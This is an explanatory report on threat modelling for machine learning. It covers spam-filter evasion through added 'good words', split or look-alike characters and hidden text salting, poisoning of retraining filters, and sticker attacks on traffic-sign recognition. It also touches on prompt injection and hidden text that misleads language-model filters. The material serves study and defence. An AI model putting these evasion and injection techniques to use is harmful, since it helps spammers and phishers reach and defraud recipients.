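# Threat Modelling for Machine Learning: The Cases of Spam Filter Evasion and Misread Traffic Signs

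## Why most machine learning models were built without an adversary in mind

A threat model is a written statement of an attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and engineers judge the security of a system against it. For example, a bank might plan for a thief who has the card but not the PIN. Makers of ordinary software have used threat models for decades, but makers of machine learning systems mostly did not. They measured how accurate a model was on typical data, and seldom asked how accurate it would be on data that someone had prepared to fool it.

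Spam filters and cars that read traffic signs both show the consequences of building models without an adversary in mind. Spammers earn money when a message gets past a filter, while attacks on sign recognition have so far come mainly from researchers using printed stickers.

### What test accuracy measures

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. Instead of writing its rules by hand, developers collect examples with correct labels, called training data, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until its outputs match most of the labels. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of photographs of cats and dogs. Training brings F(ω, X) close to Y, where F is the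 model, ω its parameters, X the photographs and Y their labels. The developers then want the model to label photographs it wasn't trained on.

Developers test a finished model on labelled examples held back from training. The share it labels correctly, called the test accuracy, predicts its accuracy on future inputs if the test examples and future inputs are random draws from one distribution, meaning one fixed pattern of which inputs turn up and how often. Under that assumption, a model that labels 99% of 10,000 test inputs correctly will, by the usual margin of error, label between about 98.8% and 99.2% of future inputs correctly. The calculation doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy if future inputs aren't drawn this way.

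Data distributions also drift without an attacker, as when a camera ages or a new product name appears in people's email. These changes don't depend on the model, but an attacker's inputs do, because the attacker chooses them after seeing how the model behaves. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) reported substantial evidence that attackers often try to break the assumptions practitioners make, including that of a stationary distribution. They described the situation as a game in which the defender chooses a learning algorithm and the attacker, possibly knowing that choice, decides how to tamper with the data before the model is evaluated.

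An attacker can interfere with a model during training or once it is in use. In poisoning, the attacker changes the training data so that the resulting model is faulty. In evasion, the attacker changes an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. An input deliberately altered to make a model err is called an adversarial example.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Training procedures work by making a quantity called the loss small. The loss L(f(x), y) compares the model's output f(x) with the correct label y; in the simplest version it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The usual objective is the average loss over the distribution of inputs and labels:

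E[L(f(x), y)]

With the 0-or-1 loss, this is just the error rate. A designer who expects evasion needs a different objective:

E[max over δ in Δ of L(f(x+δ), y)]

Here δ is a change to the input and Δ is the set of changes open to the attacker. For each input, the attacker goes through everything in Δ and keeps the change that does most damage; the average comes afterwards. For an image the plus sign is literal, since δ is a list of numbers added to the pixels. For an email it stands for edits such as inserting a word. (Poisoning needs another formula again, because there the tampering alters f.)

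The second expression depends on Δ. If Δ contains only "no change", the two objectives are equal. If Δ lets the attacker turn any input into any other, every classifier that gives more than one answer fails every time, and the worst-case loss is useless for comparing them. Between those extremes, the loss can take almost any value. Nobody can compute it until someone has specified Δ, which is one job of a threat model. Training data is not enough to specify Δ, because Δ depends on facts about the spam business, such as whether a sender can drop the web link from a message and still make money.

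Average loss and worst-case loss can be far apart. Suppose developers test a spam filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. It lets through 50 spam messages and blocks 50 legitimate ones, so its test accuracy is 99% and its average loss is 0.01. Suppose also that it relies so heavily on the subject line that rewriting the line can turn any "spam" verdict into "legitimate", though no sender in the test data had tried this. Now let Δ contain two options for spam, leaving the message alone or rewriting the subject line, and only "no change" for legitimate mail, whose senders have no reason to disguise anything. In the worst case, all 5,000 spam messages get through. With the 50 blocked legitimate messages, that makes 5,050 errors in 10,000, a worst-case loss of 0.505. Accuracy on spam falls from 99% to zero, even though the filter has not changed and still scores 99% on the original test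 set.

Even a sender who could not edit messages could get spam past the filter, because it misses 50 of the 5,000 spam messages as they stand. Anyone who finds one of those 50 by trial and error can send it a million times.

Test accuracy can rank models in the wrong order for a buyer who expects attacks, because a single figure doesn't show how accuracy changes as attacks get stronger. Biggio and Roli illustrate this in *Wild Patterns* with curves for two hypothetical classifiers, which are sketches and not based on measurements. The classifier that is more accurate without attacks loses accuracy faster as attacks get stronger, and past some point the other is the better choice.

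### Why designers left the attacker out

Most machine learning models were built without an adversary in mind partly because of how researchers measure progress. The field advanced through shared benchmarks, which are public datasets with a fixed test set on which every group reports its accuracy. A method gets no credit in these rankings for resisting tampering, and it drops if that resistance lowers its accuracy by even half a point. A fixed test set also cannot include inputs that an attacker designs in response to a model built after the set was compiled.

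Ignoring adversaries did no harm in many early uses. Nobody profits when a sorting machine misreads a handwritten postcode, and where nobody gains from an error, minimising average loss is the right goal. Practitioners still reason this way. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 of them why particular attacks did or did not matter to them. The reasons given for dismissing evasion included attackers' lack of access to the inputs (11 answers), the particular use of the model (10) and doubt that anyone would bother (7). Some of these people were probably right, since many systems give outsiders no direct means of evasion. In a later survey of 271 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, only 4.1% described systems that gave outsiders what they need for white-box evasion, where the attacker knows the model's design and parameters, and 34.6%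 described systems that did so for black-box evasion, where the attacker cannot see inside the model.

Making a model robust also takes more computation and can make it less accurate. To train against the worst case, a developer has to search for the most damaging change to every training example, and repeat the search as the model changes. If each search takes ten steps, training takes around ten times the computation. In the invented filter, the subject line carried real information about ordinary spam, so a designer who makes the filter ignore it blocks one attack but gets more messages wrong when nobody is attacking. A manager who has never seen an attack will find it hard to approve that trade.

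The division of labour also meant that each party could assume someone else was handling security. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Sometimes one person held both roles, and sometimes the two sat in different teams. Many of the security analysts assumed that the algorithms in popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already hardened against attack. Organisations that rented machine learning as a service tended to expect the provider to protect it.

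### What practitioners reported

The same interviews give the best picture of industry at the start of the decade. All 28 organisations called the security of their AI systems important, but only 5 had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only 6 were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the tools to secure their models. One analyst, who dealt daily with targeted phishing and malware, said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". The sample left out startups and leaned towards fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity. Awareness in those fields was probably above average, so industry as a whole may well have been further behind.

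Two years later the gap in expertise was still wide. In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 82% of the 139 respondents reported knowledge of machine learning, 34.5% of security and 28.7% of attacks on machine learning. Twenty-four of them (17.3%) had seen someone get around an AI system, but only five described an attack on a model, three of them evasion and two poisoning. Two of the evasion cases concerned driverless vehicles that had misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused this deliberately. The low count could mean that attacks were rare, or that few people present would have recognised one.

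In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) found a statistical link between a background in security and concern about attacks, but none for a background in machine learning. This fits the view that machine learning and security are separate professions, but the survey had 12 participants, too few to settle the question. The results also fell close to either side of the usual cut-off (a p-value of 0.05), with one of the security comparisons at 0.035 and one of the machine learning comparisons at 0.056.

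The large surveys of 2026 suggest that organisations are paying more attention to AI security, but they differ on how much. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), the share of organisations that assess the security of their AI tools before using them rose from 37% to 64% in a year, with about a third still having no process. AB magazine's *companies strengthen cyber defences* reports a sample of 804 executives, academics and security leaders in 92 countries. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) used a random sample of 2,112 businesses, more than half of them with fewer than ten employees. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and only 24% of that group had any practices for managing the security risks. Much of the gap between 64% and 24% is probably due to the different groups surveyed. Both questions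 are also broad, so a firm that checks whether a chatbot leaks customer data can answer yes without having considered evasion.

People who use a method for finding threats can still be surprised by what they find. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), practitioners tried three such methods on a system that handled sensitive customer information and took in text from outside. One practitioner called prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text that a language model processes, "a real eye-opener". Two of the methods scored slightly higher than the third, perhaps because they made users consider who the attacker might be.

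### The exception: spam filters

People who filtered email always had to consider how spammers would respond. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) described a filter that used the words in a message to estimate the probability that it was spam. On his own mail, it missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones. He discounted this result because "spam evolves", and wrote that most earlier techniques had acted like pesticides that breed a resistant strain. He argued that anyone who proposed a filter had to be able to say how well spammers would do against it if they knew exactly how it worked.

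Graham's answer amounts to a threat model, though he did not use the term. The spammer's goal is to sell. Graham put the response rate at 15 per million messages at best, which is profitable only because sending costs next to nothing. A filter that pushed the rate low enough would therefore drive senders out of business. The spammer's knowledge would be limited because each filter would learn from its own user's mail, and a spammer could not tune a message against thousands of private filters. The spammer's capability would also be limited, since he could reword a message at will but would still have to make a sales pitch and disguise the technical headers. Graham argued all this from his experience with spam and reported no attempt to beat his own filter.

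He also expected the filter to keep up by retraining. When spammers misspell a telltale word, the misspelling soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the word was. But a filter that learns from incoming mail also learns from the attacker's mail. Huang and colleagues demonstrated the danger on SpamBayes, a similar filter, using messages that contained a very large vocabulary of ordinary words. After training on these messages as spam, the filter began to score legitimate mail as spam because it contained the same words. A small percentage of such messages in the training data was enough to do serious damage. In this kind of poisoning, the attacker hopes users will lose so much real mail that they switch the filter off.

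Academic work on evasion also began with spam. Biggio and Roli trace it to studies from 2004, which showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a message past a simple filter while keeping the message readable. Many later papers date the field from 2014, when researchers drew wide attention to the same weakness in deep neural networks, the large layered models used in modern image recognition. Most builders of image classifiers therefore took up the idea of an adversary a decade after it was available.

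### Two cases

Of the two cases, spam is the one with real attackers. They send millions of messages a day, profit when one gets through, and can try again within minutes when one does not. Most attacks are evasion, because a filter weighs evidence from a message's content and the sender writes that content. Poisoning is also possible wherever a filter retrains on the mail it receives. Defenders can check their assumptions about the attacker against the mail that arrives.

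There is no such record for traffic signs. A model finds and labels signs in images from the car's camera, and the attacker alters what the camera records. *AVISE* (2026), a framework for testing the security of AI systems, calls the general technique a patch attack, in which a small printed sticker on an object makes a classifier mislabel it. The attacker might want a car to miss a stop sign or detect a sign that is not there. This is evasion because the attack happens after the model has been trained. The evidence comes from researchers' experiments, and the results change when researchers repeat them on commercially sold cars. It is also much less clear who would carry out such an attack and what they would gain. When Kumar and colleagues asked their 28 organisations which attack would hurt them most, none chose adversarial examples in the physical world, perhaps because none had cars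 or drones to protect.

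## How changing the words of a message changes a spam filter's verdict

Spam filters like Graham's give each word in a message a weight and add the weights. A sender can lower the total by adding words that are common in legitimate mail or disguising words that are common in spam. Since 2004, researchers have tried both methods on word-counting filters, and more recently on neural networks, which can also use word order and context.

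### From message to verdict

A filter first parses the message by decoding it and separating the readable text from headers and formatting code. Some filters also cut off long messages at a fixed length. The filter then splits the text into tokens, the units it counts. In the simplest design, a token is an unbroken run of letters, so "Cheap loans!" becomes "cheap" and "loans". The filter looks up each token's weight in a table built from its training mail, adds the weights, and compares the sum with a threshold. If the sum is above the threshold, the message goes to the spam folder.

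In the early 2000s the most popular way to set the weights was a method known as naive Bayes. For a message with tokens w₁ to wₙ, it computes:

log [P(spam | message) / P(legit | message)] = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(wᵢ | spam) / P(wᵢ | legit)]

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the message is spam. The first term on the right, the prior odds, depends only on the share of incoming mail that is spam. Each term in the sum is the logarithm of a token's likelihood ratio, which is how often the token appears in spam divided by how often it appears in legitimate mail. A token equally common in both has a ratio of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so it has no effect. Tokens more common in spam raise the sum, and those more common in legitimate mail lower it.

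The method is naive because it treats the tokens within each type of mail as independent. It ignores word order, and a word typical of legitimate mail counts just as much toward a legitimate verdict even if it has nothing to do with the rest of the message.

### A worked example

Suppose half of all incoming mail is spam, so the prior odds are even. A message contains three suspicious words with likelihood ratios of 20, 10 and 5. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying ratios, so the odds are 20 × 10 × 5, or 1,000 to 1 for spam. The sender then adds words that are each four times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Each has a ratio of 1/4, so it divides the odds by four.

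| Innocent words added | Odds for spam | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 15.6 to 1 | 94.0% |
| 4 | 3.9 to 1 | 79.6% |
| 5 | 0.98 to 1 | 49.4% |

Adding five words brings the odds that the message is spam just below even. Most people would rather delete some spam by hand than lose a real message, so a filter may block only messages with odds above 9 to 1 (a probability of 90%). Four added words are then enough to get the message through. The recipient still gets the same sales pitch, including all the suspicious words, with a few others added.

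The number of different words the sender needs also depends on how the filter counts repeated words. According to Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006), the filters SpamBayes and DSPAM counted a token once per message however often it appeared, while POPFile counted every occurrence. If the filter in the example counted like POPFile, one innocent word used five times would have the same effect as five different innocent words.

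The sender can also alter the suspicious words. If a space or symbol splits the word with a ratio of 20, the filter finds only fragments that are not in its table. If it gives unknown tokens a ratio of 1, the odds drop to 50 to 1, and splitting the word with a ratio of 10 as well brings them to 5 to 1. This is below the 9-to-1 threshold, so the message gets through without any innocent words. A person can still read the split words, but the trick may stop working once the filter retrains, as Graham expected of misspellings.

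### The first experiments

In 2004, Wittel and Wu tested the effect of added words on two real filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained SpamBayes on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages, and CRM114 only on the messages from that set that it misclassified, as its documentation recommended. They then added between 10 and 400 words to a very short advertisement for spyware removal that both filters caught, making 1,000 versions at each length. They drew the added words at random from a dictionary for one set of versions and from a list of common English words for the other.

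Common words worked much better than dictionary words against SpamBayes, which sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure. With 100 common words added, it labelled 943 of the 1,000 versions legitimate and the other 57 unsure. With 100 dictionary words, it labelled none legitimate and 978 unsure. Training it on the original advertisement helped only a little, and it still labelled 735 of the versions with 100 common words legitimate. CRM114 caught every version in both sets, and common words tended to raise its spam score, possibly because it detected suspicious sequences of words. The experiment showed that the attack could work, but it used a single advertisement and so could not establish how often the attack would succeed.

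A year later, Lowd and Meek ran a much larger test in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate, and tested them on 10,000 later messages. One filter used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up weights but sets them together to best predict the labels. In what Lowd and Meek called a good-word attack, a spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail so that a filter scores spam as legitimate. They calculated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

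| How the sender chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Makes the message look more like spam | Makes the message look more like spam |
| Common in ordinary English | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Common in ordinary English and rare in spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| By testing words against the filter itself | 29 | 9 |

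The ranges come from different sources of ordinary English, such as news articles and online discussions. Random words backfired because spammers already padded their messages with them, so the average dictionary word had become slight evidence of spam. In Wittel and Wu's experiment, however, adding 400 random words got 858 of 1,000 versions past SpamBayes. The two results are compatible because a word's weight depends on the mail each filter was trained on.

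The more accurate filter, maximum entropy, was also easier to evade for a sender who could test words. At the same rate of false alarms, it missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But it relied more heavily on a few words, and the one that most strongly indicated legitimate mail could by itself move a typical blocked message 63% of the way to the threshold, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. These measurements show the pattern that Biggio and Roli illustrated with two hypothetical classifiers. When Lowd and Meek retrained the maximum-entropy filter with smaller weights, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, but it was still easier to evade than naive Bayes.

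Both filters blocked 10% of legitimate mail in these tests, a high rate that partly reflects users' labelling mistakes. Lowd and Meek also briefly tested a 5% rate and found the filters more vulnerable. As the worked example shows, the sender has less evidence to cancel when a filter requires stronger evidence to block a message.

### Defences and their costs

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They added good words to the spam in half of their test mail, trained the filters further on these messages, and tested them on the other half. Before retraining, words chosen by testing cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before any attack.

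Retraining has to be fast, and someone has to supply correctly labelled examples of the new spam. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge pointed out in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (2008) that retraining also works only while spammers keep using the words in the new training data. Retraining on spam full of ordinary words can also poison a filter, as happened with SpamBayes.

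Jorgensen and colleagues wanted a defence that would work without examples of each new attack. Their filter divides a message into parts and blocks it if any part looks like spam, an approach known as multiple-instance learning. The best version puts suspicious words in one part, neutral words in another and innocent words in a third. Any innocent words that a spammer adds go into the third part, where they cannot cancel the suspicious ones.

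To test this, they sorted 36,674 emails by date into batches, trained filters on each batch and tested them on the next, with up to 500 good words added to half of the spam. They set each filter so that 90% of the messages it blocked were spam, and measured its recall, the share of all spam it caught. Adding 500 words reduced recall from 98.4% to 50.0% for naive Bayes. Since only half of the spam carried extra words, this suggests that nearly all of the altered messages got through. Recall fell from 98.6% to 56.7% for logistic regression, the two-category form of maximum entropy, but only from 96.3% to 92.7% for the three-part filter.

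The three-part filter was slightly worse than logistic regression on unaltered mail. Given one random spam message and one random legitimate message, it scored the spam higher 94.6% of the time, compared with 98.1% for logistic regression. Jorgensen and colleagues also assumed an attacker who knew every innocent word the filter used and added them all to every spam message. The three-part filter's recall then fell to 74.3%, and more than a fifth of the messages it blocked were legitimate, and they considered every filter in that test defeated.

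Two simpler designs had larger drawbacks. One cut each message in half and scored the halves separately. It caught 67.3% of spam when the 500 good words came at the end, and 50.6% when the researchers scattered them through the text. The other ignored good words, so adding them had no effect, but it never caught more than 75.7% of spam.

### Neural filters

Neural filters can use the context around a word, and many also split text differently. BERT, a language model that developers can adapt to classify messages, breaks an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces from its vocabulary. A misspelt word therefore still produces usable pieces, and the surrounding words may compensate for the misspelling.

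This helps a good deal against misspelling. In *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues (2026) tested filters on fraudulent text messages in English and Swahili. They used the F1 score, which falls with missed fraud and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect filter. Heavy misspelling and character substitution lowered one word-counting filter's score from 0.94 to 0.04. Untargeted changes lowered the scores of two transformers, the type of network behind BERT and other modern language models, by less than 3%. When the researchers targeted the tokens with the most influence inside the transformers, the scores fell from about 0.95 to 0.80 and 0.73 with misspellings, and to 0.64 and 0.62 with altered spacing. The exact figures are uncertain because the test included only about 71 fraudulent messages, but the difference between the two kinds of filter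 is very large.

BERT largely solves the problem of words broken up by spaces but is vulnerable to look-alike letters, according to *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained their own BERT filter and tested it on altered spam texts, leaving links and phone numbers intact so that the messages would still work as spam. Putting a space inside suspicious words lowered the filter's accuracy only from 99.0% to 94.1%, while replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets lowered it to 41.3%. A reader sees the same word, but the look-alike letters have different character codes, so the filter splits the text into different tokens.

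The accuracy of three spam-filtering apps for phones fell from 78–90% to 47–55% on messages with added spaces, and to 40–43% on messages with look-alike letters. Salman and colleagues also sent altered texts to an iPhone and an Android phone to check that the changes would survive sending. The look-alike letters arrived intact. Another trick, which uses control characters to reverse the order in which text appears, had fooled filters in the laboratory but did not survive sending.

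Training filters on altered messages protected them against similar alterations, but much less against look-alike letters. Salman and colleagues had more success combining several filters that split text in different ways and blocking a message if any of them flagged it. This causes more false alarms, because a legitimate message is blocked if even one filter wrongly flags it.

### Changes that would spoil the message

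Some laboratory attacks reduce a filter's accuracy by damaging the spam itself. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) tested six neural filters on three public email collections, changing characters, words and sentences. The table gives the accuracy of three of the filters on mail from the Enron collection, about half of which is spam. The LSTM is an older type of network that processes words in sequence, and DistilBERT is a compact version of BERT. When changing characters and words, the researchers targeted the words that most influenced the LSTM's verdict.

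| Change | LSTM | Transformer | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 97.2% | 97.3% |
| Random letters inserted into chosen words | 64.4% | 85.4% | 63.7% |
| Chosen words deleted | 65.4% | 85.7% | 81.3% |
| Chosen words replaced by an "unknown word" marker | 55.4% | 85.6% | 55.4% |
| Chosen words replaced by synonyms | 96.3% | 96.6% | 93.8% |
| A legitimate sentence added to spam | 98.4% | 96.3% | 92.2% |

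The changes that most reduced the filters' performance would also make a message hardest for a person to understand. Deleting the words that most strongly mark a message as spam may remove the sales pitch, and inserting letters at the rate the researchers used turned "localhost" into "loscahblhost". Replacing words with synonyms keeps a message readable, but it lowered the performance of each of the six filters by at most 3.5 percentage points. Hotoğlu and colleagues acknowledged that it is hard to verify whether an altered email still works as spam.

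They also had the language model GPT-3.5 write 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails from scratch. DistilBERT labelled 71% of them correctly, and the other five filters between 32% and 46%. These emails were readable, but the percentages don't measure evasion alone, because the filters had learned what legitimate mail looks like from the mailboxes of Enron's employees and could also have mislabelled legitimate emails that looked unfamiliar.

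The position of added text can matter as much as its content. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, adapted BERT and GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to filter two email collections, then added 11 or 23 good words to each spam message, either as a list or worked into sentences. All of the spam got through when the words were at the start of the message, 27% to 53% when they came after the first sentence, and only 1% to 12% when they were at the end. In some cases, adding words at the end let through no more spam than making no attack.

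Tang and Li attributed the pattern to the way early text influences how a language model processes what follows. But they had set both models to process only the first 32 tokens of each message, so words added at the start may have pushed the spam past the limit, and words added at the end may often have fallen outside it. Jorgensen and colleagues had found a similar effect in a filter that cut messages off at 2,500 bytes. The filter seemed fairly resistant to words added at the end, but when they raised the limit to 10,000 bytes, its recall under attack fell to 62.7%. Even if the attack on GPT-2 and BERT works with longer limits, a message that opens with a string of unrelated names would put many recipients off.

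Rewriting a whole message avoids this problem, because the result can read naturally. In *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024), researchers had language models rephrase phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or money. When the instructions included examples, the accuracy of Gmail's filter fell from 96.8% to 88.0%, and that of SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, fell from 95.8% to 86.5%. These falls are smaller than many in the laboratory studies, but the filters were in everyday use and the emails remained readable. A likely explanation comes from *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026), which found that phishing emails written by language models were closer in wording to legitimate mail than older phishing emails were.

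Large language models can also serve as filters. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3, all since superseded, and reported accuracy of up to about 95%. Translation sharply reduced some scores, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 97.2% in English to 70.9% in Bangla. The model still caught every phishing email in Bangla, and its mistakes were false alarms on legitimate mail, so translation did not help the attacker. Rewording and prompt injection did get some phishing emails past the models. Prompt injection does not work on a filter that only counts words, because such a filter cannot follow planted instructions.

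## What spam senders do in practice

The experiments on added and altered words mostly tested the part of a filter that classifies text. A working mail system also checks where a message came from, where its links lead and sometimes how it looks on screen. It can reject a message before any model processes the text, so professional senders have to prepare their addresses, links and layout as well as their wording.

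### What each layer checks and how senders respond

Microsoft's guide to the Office 365 email filter divides filtering into four phases. The first blocks internet addresses and domains with a bad record. The second checks whether the sender is who the message claims, and the third examines the text, links and attachments. After delivery, the fourth checks links again when people click on them and removes messages that turn out to be malicious. Gmail uses similar signals. Kumaran's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* lists the sending address, the domain, authentication and users' reports.

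Authentication is necessary because email lets a sender write any address in the "From" line. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich et al., 2026) explains the three standards that limit this. With SPF, the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. DKIM adds a digital signature. DMARC checks that the domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the "From" line, and specifies what the receiving server should do if it doesn't. Since 2024, Google and Yahoo have required all three from anyone who sends their users 5,000 or more messages a day, and Microsoft joined them in 2025.

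These checks establish only which domain sent a message, so a spammer can pass them by buying a domain and setting them up correctly. Luo, Young and colleagues (2024) found in *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* that 10.4% of the phishing emails delivered to a large group of organisations in January 2020 passed DMARC, compared with 30.0% of other mail. According to Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024), the security company Darktrace later found that 62% of 17.8 million phishing emails passed. The two samples differ, but wider adoption of DMARC probably explains much of the rise. Fewer than 5% of domains used it before 2019, and about half of the most popular million did by 2025. A bank's exact address has become harder to forge if the bank tells receiving servers to act on failed checks, but fewer than a fifth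 of the most popular million domains give that instruction.

Reputation checks make it hard to send spam from the same place for long. Senders can move to new addresses and domains before the old ones get a bad record, or use a service that already has a good one. Luo and colleagues found both patterns in more than 800,000 delivered phishing emails from three months in 2020 and 2021. Over a third came from reputable networks, including those of Amazon and Microsoft, which a defender cannot block without losing much legitimate mail. Many others came from networks that sent almost nothing but phishing, and these networks changed from month to month. The dataset left out mail that filters had blocked before delivery, so the reputable networks' share of all phishing sent could be lower. Fixed blocklists handle neither pattern well. The researchers gave the security company Barracuda a detector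 that continually updated its record of each network, and the detector found 3% to 5% more attacks than the company's existing classifiers.

Link checks compare a web address with lists of known malicious sites, and some filters also open the page on an isolated computer to see what it does. Senders respond by making the page hard for a machine to reach. In a campaign that Microsoft (2026) described in May, recipients had to pass several CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs, before they reached a genuine sign-in process that the attackers were secretly relaying. Other senders put the address in a QR code inside an attached document, and often change the document type. Microsoft found that the share of QR code attacks using PDF files fell from 79% in April 2026 to 58% in June, while the share using Word documents rose to 40%.

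Both methods became less common that spring. QR code attacks fell from 18.7 million in March to 8.3 million in June, and attacks with CAPTCHAs from nearly 12 million to 2.2 million. Microsoft attributes much of the fall in CAPTCHA attacks to its action in March against Tycoon2FA, a service that many apparently separate senders had depended on for rented phishing tools. Messages linked to that service fell from an average of 15.1 million a month in late 2025 to 1.2 million in June.

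Some senders leave out links. On 1 June 2026, one campaign reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. The sender used Amazon's bulk email service and a domain with working authentication, and posed as an executive asking for customer records or a change to a salary payment. The messages asked for a reply and had no link or attachment for a filter to inspect.

Image checks look for copied logos and for text inside pictures. In 2021, Microsoft described phishing emails that imitated its logo with a table of four coloured cells. The recipient saw a familiar logo, but the filter had no image file to examine. Senders also use this difference between an email's code and its appearance to mislead content models.

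### Text that only the filter reads

Most commercial email is written in HTML, the language of web pages. Its source contains the text and instructions for displaying it, such as those for size, colour and position. A mail program follows these instructions, but a simple filter discards them and keeps all the text. The filter therefore processes even text that the recipient can't see because the instructions make it too small or move it off the screen.

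Hidden text salting is the practice of putting text or characters in an email that the filter reads but the recipient does not see. A sender can hide whole paragraphs of innocent words, which is a good-word attack without the padding that usually looks odd to the recipient. A sender can also hide characters inside suspicious words, so that the filter finds fragments while the recipient sees the words intact.

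An email can also contain two complete versions of its text, one plain and one in HTML, and the recipient's email program shows one of them. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) describes senders who put the fraud in the HTML version and harmless text in the plain one. Of the phishing emails in that study, 59 (15.3%) contained a substantial amount of meaningful hidden text, often copied from legitimate sources.

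Researchers were writing about salting by 2008, and in 2021 Microsoft had already been blocking text with a font size of zero for many years. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, noticed an increase in salting in the second half of 2024. It monitored the technique from March 2024 to July 2025 and found salt most often in the body of the email, followed by attachments. Less often, senders put it in the headers or in the preheader, the line of preview text that an inbox shows after the subject.

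The salt was usually random characters, irrelevant paragraphs or comments (notes in the code that never appear on the page). Its purpose varied, as these examples from the Talos reports show.

| Where | What the sender hid | Likely purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Preheader of a fake health insurance email | A line about soup recipes | To make the message look harmless |
| Body of a fake Norton LifeLock email | Invisible characters between the letters of the brand name | To stop the filter from finding the name |
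| Body of an English email in the name of a tool retailer | French words | To make the filter treat the email as French |
| HTML attachment | Comments scattered through encoded data | To stop a scanner from decoding the file |

Cisco Talos found that Microsoft's filtering service had recorded the email's language as French, which was the intended effect of the French words. This could weaken any later check that applies only to English, although the example doesn't show that the wrong label got the message into an inbox.

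Talos described the senders as having to guess what a filter measures. A sender who suspects that it counts keywords adds words, and one who suspects that it also counts formatting instructions adds hundreds of useless instructions. To test how salt affects a language model, the researchers gave the full source of a phishing email to GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI. A short piece of hidden text changed the model's assessment from "neutral" to "positive", and another changed the request it identified from taking action to scheduling a meeting. The two demonstrations used one email and a model that is now old, and nobody had told the model which text was invisible.

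Talos also reported that hidden content was much more common in malicious mail than in legitimate mail, but did not give a ratio. It compared emails from 30 July to 1 September 2025 that customers had reclassified, which are not a random sample of all mail. It counted any message with one of several formatting instructions that can hide content. Legitimate companies use the same instructions to hide tracking images and to store separate layouts for phones and computers, so a filter that blocked every email with hidden content would block many newsletters.

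### One invisible character

An account by Microsoft follows a single salting trick day by day, from its sudden appearance in February 2026 until the senders dropped it. The company's researchers had written a rule to find something else, emails with hidden instructions for AI models. The rule searched for tag characters, a set of invisible characters that mirror ordinary letters and punctuation. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, had included them for marking the language of a text, but hardly anyone uses them now. The first version of the rule kept catching harmless emails with the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales, which contain tag characters. After the researchers excluded these emoji, most of the remaining messages came from security systems or from people testing them.

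On 8 February the rule flagged about 21,000 messages, and the next day more than 1.3 million. The researchers looked at a sample and found emails offering business loans and lines of credit, with no instructions for AI models. The senders had put one invisible character inside financial words such as "funding". Recipients saw the normal word, but a filter searching for those seven letters in a row would not find them.

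| Date in 2026 | Messages flagged |
|---|---|
| 8 February | About 21,000 |
| 9 February | More than 1.3 million |
| 11 February | More than 2.3 million |
| 26 February | 2.37 million, the highest daily figure |
| Late March | About 80% fewer per weekday |
| After 15 May | A sharp drop, then low numbers until mid-June |

The senders worked on weekdays and stopped almost completely at weekends, which Microsoft considers typical of scheduled bulk mailing. Weekdays may also have suited loan offers aimed at businesses.

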